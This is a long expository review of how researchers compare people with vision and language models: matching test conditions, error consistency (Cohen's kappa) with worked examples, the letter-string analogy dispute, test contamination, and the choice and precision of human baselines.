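The machine search still shows that a sudden collapse isn't unique to people, but people and machines need different fragments. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) found the reverse of the original result: people had only a small gap on fragments selected by testing a network. Funke and colleagues point out that, by the original reasoning, people would then lack features critical for recognition, which is absurd. Firestone thinks that a difference in preferred fragments matters less than a difference in the kind of process. That seems right for a theory of vision, but the fragments would matter a great deal to someone who has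 to predict which pictures a machine will misread.

### Closed contours

People can easily see whether a line forms a closed shape, even among distracting lines. Psychologists think this involves combining information from across the whole picture. Image networks were known to rely heavily on small local details, so Funke and colleagues expected the task to be difficult for them.

One experiment used pictures of an outline made of three to nine straight segments, either closed or with a gap, among 10 to 25 other lines. People saw two pictures for a tenth of a second each and correctly picked the one with the closed outline 88.4% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used neural network with 50 layers, was trained on 14,000 of these pictures. It then classified new ones one at a time, with no equivalent of the brief flash, and got 99.95% right.

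The researchers then tested the network, without more training, on 15 variations of the pictures, and the results suggest that it had not learned what a closed shape is. It did well with moderately sized curved outlines and with outlines that had more sides than before, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed in thickness or colour. People scored 90.5% when the lines were white instead of black, after a short practice session with the new colour. The researchers assumed that people would also manage the other variations, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

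BagNet-33, a network that adds up evidence from small patches, reached nearly 90% after training on the task, which showed that the task could mostly be solved without seeing the whole outline. The pictures contained an accidental clue, because the segments of the distracting lines were all at least 32 pixels long, and so a shorter segment with a loose end had to belong to an open outline.

To test whether ResNet-50 had used the same clue, Funke and colleagues added short segments to the distracting lines, which made the clue unreliable. BagNet-33 failed on these pictures and ResNet-50 did well, so ResNet-50 cannot have relied heavily on the clue. Its actual method remains unknown. Its failures with new colours suggest that the method was not the human one, although the researchers allow for Firestone's distinction between performance and competence.

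### Same or different

Firestone's example of a deep difference is based on evidence from Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), who used 23 visual puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver has to find the rule that sorts simple line drawings into two groups. Networks learned spatial rules, such as whether one shape was inside another, but stayed at or near chance when the rule was whether two shapes were the same. People needed six examples to solve one of these same-different puzzles, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

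Firestone checked whether a difference in constraints could explain this. The limits of human eyesight could not, because the networks were the ones that failed. The response options could not either, because people and networks chose between the same two answers. The drawings did not seem to be tailored to people, since ducklings, pigeons and insects can do similar tasks. He concluded that the difference between people and these particular networks was probably deep.

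The networks that had failed had at most six layers. Funke and colleagues used ResNet-50, which had already learned to classify photographs, and trained it on 28,000 examples of each puzzle. It scored above 90% on all 23 puzzles, so the earlier failure was specific to small networks trained in a certain way. Kim and colleagues had suggested that same-different judgements probably need feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones, as happens in attention and working memory. Signals in ResNet-50 travel only forwards, so these puzzles don't require feedback, although people may well use it.

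With only 1,000 examples, ResNet-50 still did worse on same-different puzzles than on spatial ones, and Firestone, who knew of the result, called its solution inefficient. But comparing the six examples people needed with the network's 28,000 leaves out people's years of visual experience. Perhaps people without that experience would also find sameness harder to learn than position, but nobody can run that experiment. Firestone was wise to limit his conclusion to the networks that Kim and colleagues had tested, because his checks concerned the test conditions and could not show what a larger network would do.

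From their three cases, Funke and colleagues drew a checklist of five points:

- Isolate the property under study. People and networks differ in many ways at once, so it helps to build a network that differs from another in just one respect, as BagNet-33 was built to use only local information.
- Align the testing conditions, and state any differences that remain. For example, showing a picture for a tenth of a second has no direct equivalent for a network that processes each picture in a single pass.
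- Distinguish a mechanism that is sufficient from one that is necessary. A network can reproduce the "rotating snakes" illusion, in which a still pattern seems to move. In people the illusion requires blinks or small eye movements, which the network doesn't have.
- Test whether the finding generalises. Training on pictures with altered textures helps networks to cope with several kinds of distortion, but it probably would not protect them from pictures designed to fool them.
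- Resist human bias. Observers readily see fear or love in the movements of toy vehicles that follow a few simple rules.

### Changing the conditions for one side

An adversarial image is designed to make a machine give the wrong label. Often the change to the original image is too small for people to notice, and some researchers took this as evidence that people and machines process images very differently. Firestone notes that some of these changes are too small to appear on an ordinary screen. A person looking at the screen would then not be shown the altered image.

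According to Firestone, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) limited the machines by passing each picture through a model of the human retina. They searched for changes to the pictures that would still fool several networks after this step. The changes they found were visible. When they altered a picture of a cat so that the networks labelled it a dog, the cat gained doglike features, and people who saw it briefly also classified it as a dog. The brief viewing also limited the people, since it left them little time for anything beyond the fast early stages of vision.

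The experiment therefore changed the conditions for both people and machines, and it used different pictures from the ones that started the argument. It shows that some changes that fool machines can also fool people. It does not explain all adversarial images, and Firestone does not claim that it does.

Zhou and Firestone (2019) instead restricted people's answers to a set of labels. They used patterns that look meaningless, such as grey bars on a swirling background, but to which a network confidently gives a familiar label, such as "crossword puzzle". For each pattern, participants chose between the network's label and one or more others drawn at random from its vocabulary, such as "bagel" or "starfish". They chose the network's label more often than expected by chance, but this is weaker evidence of similarity when the alternatives are easy to reject, as "bagel" is for a pattern of bars.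 Funke and colleagues cite later work by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), which found that the choice of pictures and labels greatly affected how similar people and machines appeared.

For hearing, Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, changed what counted as understanding. Other researchers had removed from spoken commands the sound features that a speech-recognition program did not use. The program still recognised the commands, but no listener could write them down, and the researchers concluded that people heard meaningless noise. But a listener who caught only "9-1-1" in a command to phone the emergency services would also have failed this test, despite understanding the most important part.

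Lepori and Firestone ran five online experiments with 100 people each. In the first, participants heard 54 garbled phrases, each paired with the same recording played backwards, and said which contained English. The two recordings matched in length, loudness and pitch. The second also tested whether participants could tell speech from non-speech. In the third and fourth, participants supplied the last word of familiar phrases, such as "It is no use crying over spilled". In the fifth, they solved simple sums. People succeeded at all five tasks to some extent, and the results held even when the analysis included participants who had failed checks on their attention or sound quality.

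The first two experiments are weaker evidence, because recognising that a recording contains speech requires little understanding. The experiment with sums is stronger, because listeners had to make out the numbers. Even so, people had an easier task than the speech-recognition program, which had to produce whole commands. The experiments show that people could get some meaning from the recordings, but not that they understood them as well as the program did. Lepori and Firestone leave open whether machines' direct answers, like people's, might understate their abilities.

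Researchers can also change the data a machine learns from. When shown a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture, people say "cat", but many image networks said "elephant". In an experiment Firestone describes, Geirhos and others (2019) trained networks on pictures whose textures did not help distinguish the categories, and the networks learned to classify by shape. The networks had been able to use shape all along, but their usual training pictures had not required it.

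### Error consistency

Two subjects with the same accuracy can fail on different pictures, much as a group of AI agents can match a group of people on average but not in detail. Error consistency measures how far two subjects succeed and fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists and doctors use to measure agreement between two raters:

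κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items on which both subjects are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what this share would be if their errors were independent. For subjects with accuracies p₁ and p₂, it is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Suppose two subjects each get 80 of 100 pictures right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 64 pictures (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on about 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so the expected agreement is 0.68. If they actually agree on 76, they share 8 errors instead of the expected 4, and κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25. κ would be 1 if they shared all 20 errors and 0 if they shared only the expected 4. A negative κ would mean that they tended to fail on different pictures.

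The measure records only whether each answer is right, so two subjects count as agreeing if one calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a boat.

Geirhos and colleagues applied it to existing data from ten people and a set of convolutional networks, an older design that builds up its analysis of a picture from small patches. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. Some of the pictures had the shape of one object and the texture of another, as with the cat in elephant skin. On these, the average values of κ were as follows:

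| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Person and person | 0.331 |
| Person and AlexNet (2012) | 0.080 |
| Person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| Person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S was a network with feedback, modelled on the brain, that its designers had called the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. Its errors resembled those of an ordinary network far more than those of people, and it resembled people no better than AlexNet did. Networks also agreed strongly with each other on line drawings and silhouettes. Networks with higher accuracy on ordinary photographs made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or on pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

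Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably used different strategies. They regard similar errors as necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient, since two sorting programs can use different steps and always return the same list. Inferring different strategies from dissimilar errors also needs some care, because errors that come partly from lapses of attention will not closely match anyone's, even those of a subject with the same strategy. The figure for pairs of people is therefore the fair ceiling, as the human figure was in *CogGym*.

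### How far to trust the number

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a more intuitive meaning. If one subject copies a certain share of another's results and otherwise succeeds or fails independently, with the same accuracy, κ equals the share copied. In the example with 100 pictures, one would expect a κ of 0.25 if the second subject copied a quarter of the first subject's results.

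This simple reading fails when accuracies differ, because the difference limits κ. Suppose a person gets 75% of pictures right and a model gets 95%. Even if the person also fails on every picture that the model gets wrong, they agree on only 80% of the pictures. The expected agreement is 0.725, so κ can be at most 0.075 / 0.275, or about 0.27. If the model were perfect, κ would be 0 whatever the person did. A model can therefore appear less human-like because it has become more accurate. People usually have similar accuracies, so the limit on κ is usually higher when they are compared with each other.

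Klein and colleagues also found that earlier researchers had often reported κ without any indication of its uncertainty. They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, in which a computer draws trials at random from the real data, allowing repeats, until it has a new data set of the same size, and then recalculates κ. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In simulations with 400 trials, this range was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the differences that researchers had reported between people and machines.

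A reanalysis of well-known results from 52 models and several people on 17 kinds of distorted pictures upheld the main finding that people agree with each other more than models agree with people. Most of the model ranking was much less certain. On Brain-Score, which uses the same human data, any of the top ten models apart from the leader could have been the second most human-like.

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per subject, with accuracies around 75% and no higher than 90%. Experimenters may therefore have to make the pictures harder, and then ask which kinds of difficulty are comparable.

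### Newer models and their errors

Blur and visual noise have no common unit, so Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, ranked distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy, measured against the normal variation between people on undistorted pictures. They left out the most extreme distortions because people were only guessing and no longer agreed with each other.

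Models that had learned from pictures together with text, such as CLIP and BLIP, made human-like errors most consistently. Vision transformers, a newer design that can relate distant parts of a picture directly, were the least human-like under mild distortion, even though they were often more accurate. Under severe distortion, they resembled people more than convolutional networks did. No model came close to the level of agreement between people.

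Xu and colleagues also measured how often two subjects who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer. With low-contrast pictures, people tended to fail on the same items but seldom made the same mistake, which error consistency alone would not have shown. Xu and colleagues' rankings combine the two measures, so unequal accuracies still affect them. For example, convolutional networks had almost no error consistency with people under severe blur, perhaps partly because their accuracy had fallen well below the human level.

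*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compared models with ten observers on silhouettes, and also found that higher accuracy did not come with more agreement with the most common human answer. Changing the input can bring models closer to people. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports this for filtering that removes fine detail from pictures, and *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) reports it for models of cognition given more realistic sensory input. These results fit the idea behind the retina experiment, that some differences between models and people begin with the input each receives. But filtering can also lower a very accurate model's score towards the human one, which by itself raises the highest κ the model can reach.

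Many current models can describe a picture and answer questions about it. Researchers can check whether such a model's errors are random by running it several times on the same pictures. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) did this with six models that had to follow coloured paths through a tangle, using 300 pictures for each model. Agreement between runs of the same model (κ) ranged from 0.64 for Kimi-K3 to 0.96 for GLM-4.6V, with GPT-5.4 at 0.78. When two runs both failed on a picture, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence of colours 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. The errors were therefore mostly systematic.

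These values are not comparable with the 0.331 for pairs of people, because repeated runs of one model are more like one person retaking the test than several people each taking it once. A fair comparison would need the same people to repeat the test.

Models have matched or passed human accuracy on clear photographs of objects for years, but they do much worse on tasks that require inspecting a picture part by part. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models in July 2026 on 85 such tasks, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, both at their highest effort settings. Three people are too few to represent the public, but they all scored between 94.1% and 97.6%, so sampling error could hardly explain so large a gap. Newer models have since come out, but people were also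 far ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the test by Guo and colleagues, which suggests that the human lead is not confined to one benchmark.

Error consistency (κ) provides almost no information when accuracies are this far apart. For a person at 96.1% and a model at 10.6%, the highest possible κ is about 0.01, even if the person succeeds on every item the model solves. To learn whether current models fail on such pictures in a human-like way, researchers would have to make the test easier for the models or harder for people, for example by showing them each picture only briefly. The testing conditions would then be deliberately unequal, and researchers would need to show that the change had not altered the kind of errors people make.

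## Language models taking tests written for people

Vision researchers have to work out what a network should receive in place of a brief look at a picture, and researchers who test language models have a similar problem. Many psychology tests consist of written questions with written answers, so researchers can paste the questions into a prompt. But people in an experiment also get practice, pay, a page to look back at and a memory of earlier questions, and the pasted text leaves most of this out.

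### Turning an experiment into a prompt

A letter-string analogy is a puzzle such as this: if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", how should "i j k l" change? Most people answer "i j k m". Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such puzzles to 263 people and three of OpenAI's GPT models. The conditions differed in several ways:

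| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | A simple example, then its solution | None |
| Earlier problems | 14 problems in one session | One problem per prompt |
| Incentive | $7, withheld for failing attention checks | None |
| Wording | One set of instructions | The best-scoring of three prompts |

Some of these differences favoured the participants, who had seen a solved example and could get used to the puzzles. The models had neither advantage, but they were given the prompt wording that worked best for them. Every model scored lower with a rejected prompt that resembled the human instructions and included a solved example, so copying those instructions would have made the conditions look more alike but lowered the models' scores.

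Tests that use pictures change more when they are adapted for language models. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) discusses Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people work out which shape completes a grid. Researchers replaced the shapes with digits that stand for features such as type, size and colour. The rules linking the rows arguably stay the same, but a person taking the original test has to notice which features matter, while the model receives those features already picked out.

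Converting a test to text can also remove the need to memorise. In a common part of adult intelligence tests, an examiner reads out a mixed series of letters and numbers, and the person repeats them in sorted order. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) includes a text version of such a task, which displays the whole string and offers four possible answers. One difficult item has more than 200 characters. Nobody could sort that many from memory, but with the string in view, the item tests careful sorting.

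Repeating a test also affects people and models differently. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, seven models attempted each of twelve reasoning puzzles ten times because the models' answers varied between runs. People normally get each puzzle once. A person who saw a puzzle ten times would remember it, but a model starts each run with no memory of the earlier ones.

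The answer format can change which ability a test measures. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, used puzzles like this one: a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so how much does the coat cost? The correct answer is $1.50 and the tempting one is $3. Given only the correct and tempting answers, small models slightly favoured the correct ones, but they assigned much higher probability to other, stranger answers than to either. The two-option format therefore made them look better at avoiding tempting answers than they were.

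Ivanova warns that even dialect, capitalisation and punctuation can affect a model's answers, because the model uses them as clues to what kind of person is writing. She recommends testing the exact wording on people if nobody has done so.

### Asking about a sentence or measuring its probability

English speakers know that "every child has studied" is correct and "every child have studied" is not. Researchers can test whether a language model is sensitive to the difference in two ways.

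One is to measure the probability that the model gives to each sentence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far, and multiplying these gives the probability of the sentence:

P(every child has studied) = P(every) × P(child | every) × P(has | every child) × P(studied | every child has)

The first two factors are the same for both sentences. Suppose that after "every child" the model gives "has" a probability of 0.1 and "have" 0.002, and that "studied" is equally likely after either. The correct sentence is then 50 times as probable (0.1 / 0.002), so the model passes this item without anyone asking it a question.

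The other way to test which sentence a model prefers is to ask it. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) showed models both sentences, asked which was better English and requested the answer 1 or 2. To answer correctly, the model has to interpret the question, compare the sentences and connect its preference to a number, so the question adds auxiliary task demands.

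Hu and Levy tested six older models on 735 such sentence pairs and on three other tasks, such as predicting the last word of a sentence. Measuring probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The models did better when they saw both sentences than when they had to say whether a single sentence was good English. The further a question was from predicting the next word, the less the answers agreed with the measured probabilities.

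One group of linguists prompted GPT-3 for judgements of rare constructions and concluded that it failed to understand even common words. Hu and Levy reply that such a failure is inconclusive, because the model may have the relevant information without being able to report it. Hu and Levy's own tests used only three wordings and gave no solved examples, so better prompts might have narrowed the difference they found between prompted answers and direct probability measurements.

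Hu and Frank tested whether the difference between scores from measuring probabilities and scores from asking the model depends on the model's size. They used 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable weights in the network. To compare models with very different scores, they used log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If a small model scores 80% when researchers measure probabilities and 55% when they ask it, the gap is ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.55/0.45), or about 1.19. For a large model that scores 95% and 90%, the gap is about 0.75. Log odds stretch the scale near 100%, so the gap doesn't shrink just because both scores are near the maximum.

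The gap generally shrank as models grew, but on grammar it stayed fairly flat in the Pythia and OLMo families, where the tested models scored near chance when asked about grammar. Hu and Frank compare their findings to research on children, where a demanding test can hide what younger children know, but they do not claim that a small model resembles a child.

### Which measure matches people

Asking a model which of two sentences is better is closer to how linguists collect judgements from speakers than measuring the model's probabilities is. Hu and Frank liken measuring probabilities to timing people's reactions when they hear a word. Comparing human judgements with model probabilities therefore mixes two methods. That can be reasonable if the research question is whether a model has learned the grammar, since a question that is trivial for an adult may be a serious obstacle for a small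 model. But someone who wants to know whether the model can correct a student's essay should ask it.

Any comparison between a language model and people relies on what Shah and colleagues call a linking hypothesis, an assumption about how the model's output corresponds to a human measure. One common hypothesis uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, and predicts that people take longer to read words with higher surprisal. This prediction often holds, but larger models do not necessarily predict reading times better, so a model can be better at grammar without being more like a human reader. Other researchers compare how long people take to answer with how much intermediate text a reasoning model produces, but that text may not reflect what determined the model's answer.

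Probability is also different from grammatical correctness. A model might well give the grammatical sentence "every child has photosynthesised" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "every child have studied", because the first is absurd. Researchers therefore compare pairs of sentences that differ in only one word or feature.

In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 native English speakers which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to encounter, a question closer to what a language model computes. With random pairs, nine models predicted people's choices about equally well. The researchers then searched for pairs that two models ranked in opposite order. For example, GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" than to "Rust is generally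 caused by salt and sand", but all ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust.

Golan and colleagues also altered natural sentences word by word, keeping only changes that did not lower the probability a model assigned to the sentence. People usually preferred the original, so every model predicted their choices worse than chance. Because the researchers used the model's own probabilities to select the altered sentences, this result shows that the models make such errors, but not how often the errors would matter in ordinary text. The models are now very old, and GPT-2 was the best of them.

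Hu and Levy suggest treating a model's probabilities as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects any such distinction for language models. He argues that more time may help people recover from a mistake in grammar but does nothing for a model. This argument is weaker now that many models reason before answering, because the extra computation often corrects their mistakes.

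Researchers can test many closed models only by asking them questions, because they can't see the models' probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI removed access to the probabilities they had been using from one of its models.

### Training for people and none for models

Some comparisons ask people and models the same question but prepare only the people. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about sentences in which a verb must agree with a distant subject. In "the keys that the man by the doors holds are heavy", for example, "are" must agree with "keys", not with the nearer nouns "man" and "doors". Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did better than language models on difficult sentences with one clause nested inside another.

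But the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no solved examples. Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the prompt, to stand in for the people's training. The models then did as well as people or better, and could also handle sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had seen.

The examples probably helped the models by showing them what the task was. Grammar learned from the examples seems unlikely to explain much of the improvement, since a handful of sentences contains little grammar compared with a model's training text. The people's training could also have taught them grammar, so this concern does not justify withholding examples from the models alone.

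### The same bad instructions for both

Researchers can also misjudge a model if they are wrong about what people would do. Webson and Pavlick found that several language models did a reading task about as well with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with proper ones. This made them doubt that models use instructions as people do, because they assumed that people would do badly with bad instructions.

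*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption. The reading task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first. The misleading items came with an instruction to do something else, and following it always led to the opposite answer. In one item, the first sentence was about a male rabbit being called a buck and a female a doe. The instruction was to judge whether it shared many words with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". Someone following that instruction would answer yes, although the correct answer to the reading task is no.

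To keep people from learning the task, the researchers gave each person just one test item, followed by some control questions. They collected 597 responses online and excluded 93 people who finished too fast. Participants earned 50 cents, plus 10 cents for each correct answer. The models received the same test items.

When the instructions were misleading, people tended to follow them. T0++ and Flan-T5, two models trained to follow instructions, often did the reading task anyway. GPT-3.5 did this less often, and GPT-4 came closer to what people did, though its behaviour varied a lot from one instruction to another.

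People did the reading task even when the instructions were irrelevant. With a remark about Middle English inserted between the sentences, people scored 79%, GPT-4 75%, GPT-3.5 67%, and the other two models 83%. A model's success despite irrelevant text is therefore not evidence that it treats instructions differently from people. However, people and at least the older models did respond differently to the misleading instructions.

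As the researchers acknowledge, people shown two sentences and a question mark may naturally judge whether one sentence follows from the other, so they might be less successful at guessing a different task. Excluding the fastest participants probably also removed some who had not read the instructions, which would make people look more obedient.

### The letter-string dispute

Letter-string analogies have no single correct answer. For example, changing "i j k l" to "i j k e" follows the valid rule of replacing the last letter with "e". Researchers mark as correct the answer they think reflects the more abstract rule, and everyone in this dispute scored answers this way.

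In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) compared GPT-3 with 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of letter-string problem, and Webb and colleagues concluded that it had learned to reason by analogy without training on the task.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar problems in training. They shuffled the alphabet, so that it began "x y l k w b", and made some problems require skipping a letter. GPT-3's accuracy fell close to zero on several types of problem, while 121 students still did well. GPT-3 did much better at deleting a repeated letter and at sorting, neither of which requires finding a new letter. The conditions were not quite equal, because the students received an extra example to introduce the shuffled alphabet.

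In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) varied how much the alphabet was shuffled and also used invented alphabets made of symbols. Across all the alphabets, 136 people averaged 75%, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well however much the alphabet was shuffled, while the models got worse with more shuffling, and especially with symbols. To check that the models understood the new alphabets, the researchers asked them which letter came before or after another in each one. GPT-4 was right at least 93% of the time for every kind of alphabet.

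Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that solving a puzzle with a shuffled alphabet requires converting letters to positions, a form of counting that language models did badly. If so, the low scores reflected poor counting rather than poor analogical reasoning. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to find the positions of letters and then did about as well as people, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse.

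This result makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation, but it does not isolate the effect of counting. The version without code had to give only its answer, while the version with code could reason at length, so the improvement could have come from the code, the reasoning or both. The researchers also set the version with code to choose its words more randomly and made it try again when it declined to answer. It attempted only 120 problems, too few to rule out a moderate difference from people.

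Lewis and Mitchell answered in their longer study that solving the puzzles only requires knowing which letter comes next in the shuffled alphabet, not that "b" is the sixth letter, and that the models had passed a test of finding the next letter. They added that letter-string puzzles were never meant to involve arithmetic, and that the version of GPT-4 with code did less well on repairing and sorting sequences, where positions are less useful.

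The comprehension check weakens the counting explanation but does not refute it. GPT-4 could find one letter's neighbour when that was the whole task, but a puzzle requires finding several relations between letters and applying one, and GPT-4 had to do this without writing anything down. Even so, Lewis and Mitchell's first study used only neighbouring letters, so there was little to count. A better test would let GPT-4 reason at length without code, or give both people and models a list of each letter's neighbours.

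Lewis and Mitchell's longer study also included digit matrices, grids of numbers with one missing entry, where shuffled alphabets cannot be the problem:

| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 scored higher than people when the missing entry was the last one, but almost 30 points lower when it could be anywhere. In a separate check, it correctly located the blank in all nine positions, so it understood the layout. GPT-4 may do better when the blank is last because the answer is then the next piece of text, which language models learn to predict. If so, it has a weakness that people do not share, but a narrower one than an inability to reason by analogy. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected its score, which is evidence against GPT-4 having merely memorised patterns of numbers.

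People were not fully robust either. When letter-string puzzles combined three further changes, such as reversing the order and doubling the letters, people scored 26% and GPT-4 scored 19.5%.

Other studies of the same question give mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), children and adults carried analogies over to unfamiliar domains, but the models did not. The review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes a test combining symbols with word meanings, on which Claude 3 matched people but two other models did worse.

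The title of Lewis and Mitchell's longer study (2025) refers only to "GPT models", which suits the evidence better. Those models are now several generations old, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out models trained to reason. Even small models can now solve some of the simplest puzzles. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), after seeing two examples, two small open models largely solved puzzles that move the last letter forward, though they did less well at moving the first letter back. No people took the same test, so these results show that models have progressed but not how they now compare with people.

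### Test items in the training data

A model's training data may include the questions and answers from published tests, which is a problem for both sides of the dispute. Webb and colleagues acknowledged during peer review that websites discuss letter-string puzzles, but they argue that their digit matrices were new. Hodel and West asked ChatGPT for examples of letter-string puzzles, and it gave some. As they say, this is weak evidence that GPT-3 had seen such puzzles, because ChatGPT had more training data.

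Ivanova advises against using famous test items, even with small changes, because a model that has often read about a trophy that will not fit into a suitcase can probably transfer the answer to a prize that will not fit. Writing new items is also difficult. The Winograd Schema Challenge had fewer than 300 items, all written by experts and now available online. Its successor, WinoGrande, had many more items, written by online workers, but some contained typing errors or assumed that anyone good at maths must be a professor.

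Rewording an old item can make it harder for people as well as models. Lewis and Mitchell took 18 published puzzles, in which the solver decides which of two stories is more like a third, and rewrote the correct stories to remove similarities in wording. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. With only 18 puzzles, the six-point difference between these drops is too small to be much evidence that GPT-4 had relied on memory or superficial clues.

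In the same experiment, GPT-4's accuracy also depended on the order of the answers. It was right on all 18 original puzzles when the correct story came first, but on only 13 when that story came second. People scored 78% in either order. An experimenter who always put the correct story first would have concluded that GPT-4 was far ahead of people.

A model may also recognise an experiment and reproduce its published result. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which runs published studies on AI systems, tested this with four models and two studies, using original, reworded and anonymised materials. Recognition was neither necessary nor sufficient for matching the human results. GPT-OSS-120b did not recognise a study of whether people call a side effect intentional, but still reproduced its results. Two models usually recognised the trust game, in which one player decides how much money to entrust to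 another, but did not behave like the original participants.

*HumanStudy-Bench* argues that any remaining effect of exposure would raise the models' scores, so the true gap between people and models would be at least as large as the measured one. This argument is reasonable if models copy the human results they have read about. But a model that has read a textbook analysis of the trust game might give the textbook answer instead, which would make it less like the original participants.

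### New model runs and old human data

Testing people is slow and expensive, so many researchers test only the models and compare their answers with published human data from earlier studies. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) does this with four studies of how people reason towards conclusions they want to reach. The original studies had 8,558 participants, and the replication collected 3,574 model answers. It scaled the smallest human group down to 44 answers per model condition and scaled the other groups in proportion. The models received the original information and questions, but had to give each answer as a question number followed by a numeric response.

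Archived data makes large comparisons affordable, and anyone can check the human results. But it also fixes the human testing conditions. If a model does badly, researchers can reword the test for the model, but they can't find out how the original participants would have responded to the new wording. *HumanStudy-Bench* keeps the logic of each study unchanged because a different experiment would need new human data. Even a change of wording can matter, as the drop in people's scores on the rewritten stories shows.

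The world may also have changed since the people were tested. One of the motivated-reasoning studies dates from 2013, and current models have learned from text about later events. If a model answers a political question differently from the participants, those events could be the reason as much as any difference between people and machines.

New human data sometimes reverses the result. Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 beat 57 students on most types of letter-string puzzle. Lewis and Mitchell repeated the simplest of these puzzles with the ordinary alphabet and found roughly the same scores for GPT-3. But their paid online participants did better than the students had, and the GPT models generally scored below these participants' average.

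## Test scores set against a human reference group

Any benchmark's "human level" depends on who took the test, how many people took it, which questions they saw and how the researchers combined their answers into one number. On the letter-string puzzles, changing the participants was enough to put GPT-3 below people instead of above them.

### Several human scores from one group

Suppose five people answer 100 yes-or-no questions and score 58, 65, 69, 73 and 85. The two with the highest scores work in the field that the questions cover. A model scores 78. All these numbers are made up, but each of the following could appear in a paper as the human baseline:

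| Human baseline | Score | Model's 78 is |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five people | 70 | above it |
| Mean of the two specialists | 79 | below it |
| Majority vote | 84 | below it |
| Best person | 85 | below it |

The majority vote is the answer that at least three of the five people gave to a question. If people make mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time, because it fails only when three or more people miss the same question. Voting helps less if they share misconceptions.

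The right baseline depends on the claim. The mean suits a claim about typical members of the group, and the specialists' mean suits a claim about replacing specialists. The group's majority vote is a harsh standard for a model that answers once, since voting over several runs might improve the model's score too. The highest individual score is hard to compare between studies because it tends to rise as researchers recruit more people.

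### How precise the human figure is

The five scores have a standard deviation, a measure of their spread around the mean, of about 10 points. Dividing this by the square root of the number of people gives the standard error of the mean, 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. Multiplying the standard error by 2.78, a factor that allows for estimating the spread from only five scores, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12 points either side of the mean. The mean of the population these people came from could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 82. With the same spread, the margin would be 4.7 points for 20 people and 2 points for 100.

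These margins cover only chance differences in who took part. Testing 10,000 students would give a precise figure for students, but that figure might still be misleading about everyone else.

The questions are a sample too. If someone drew the 100 questions at random from a large pool, the model's score of 78 has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Some of this uncertainty cancels out when people and the model answer the same questions, because an easy set of questions raises both scores.

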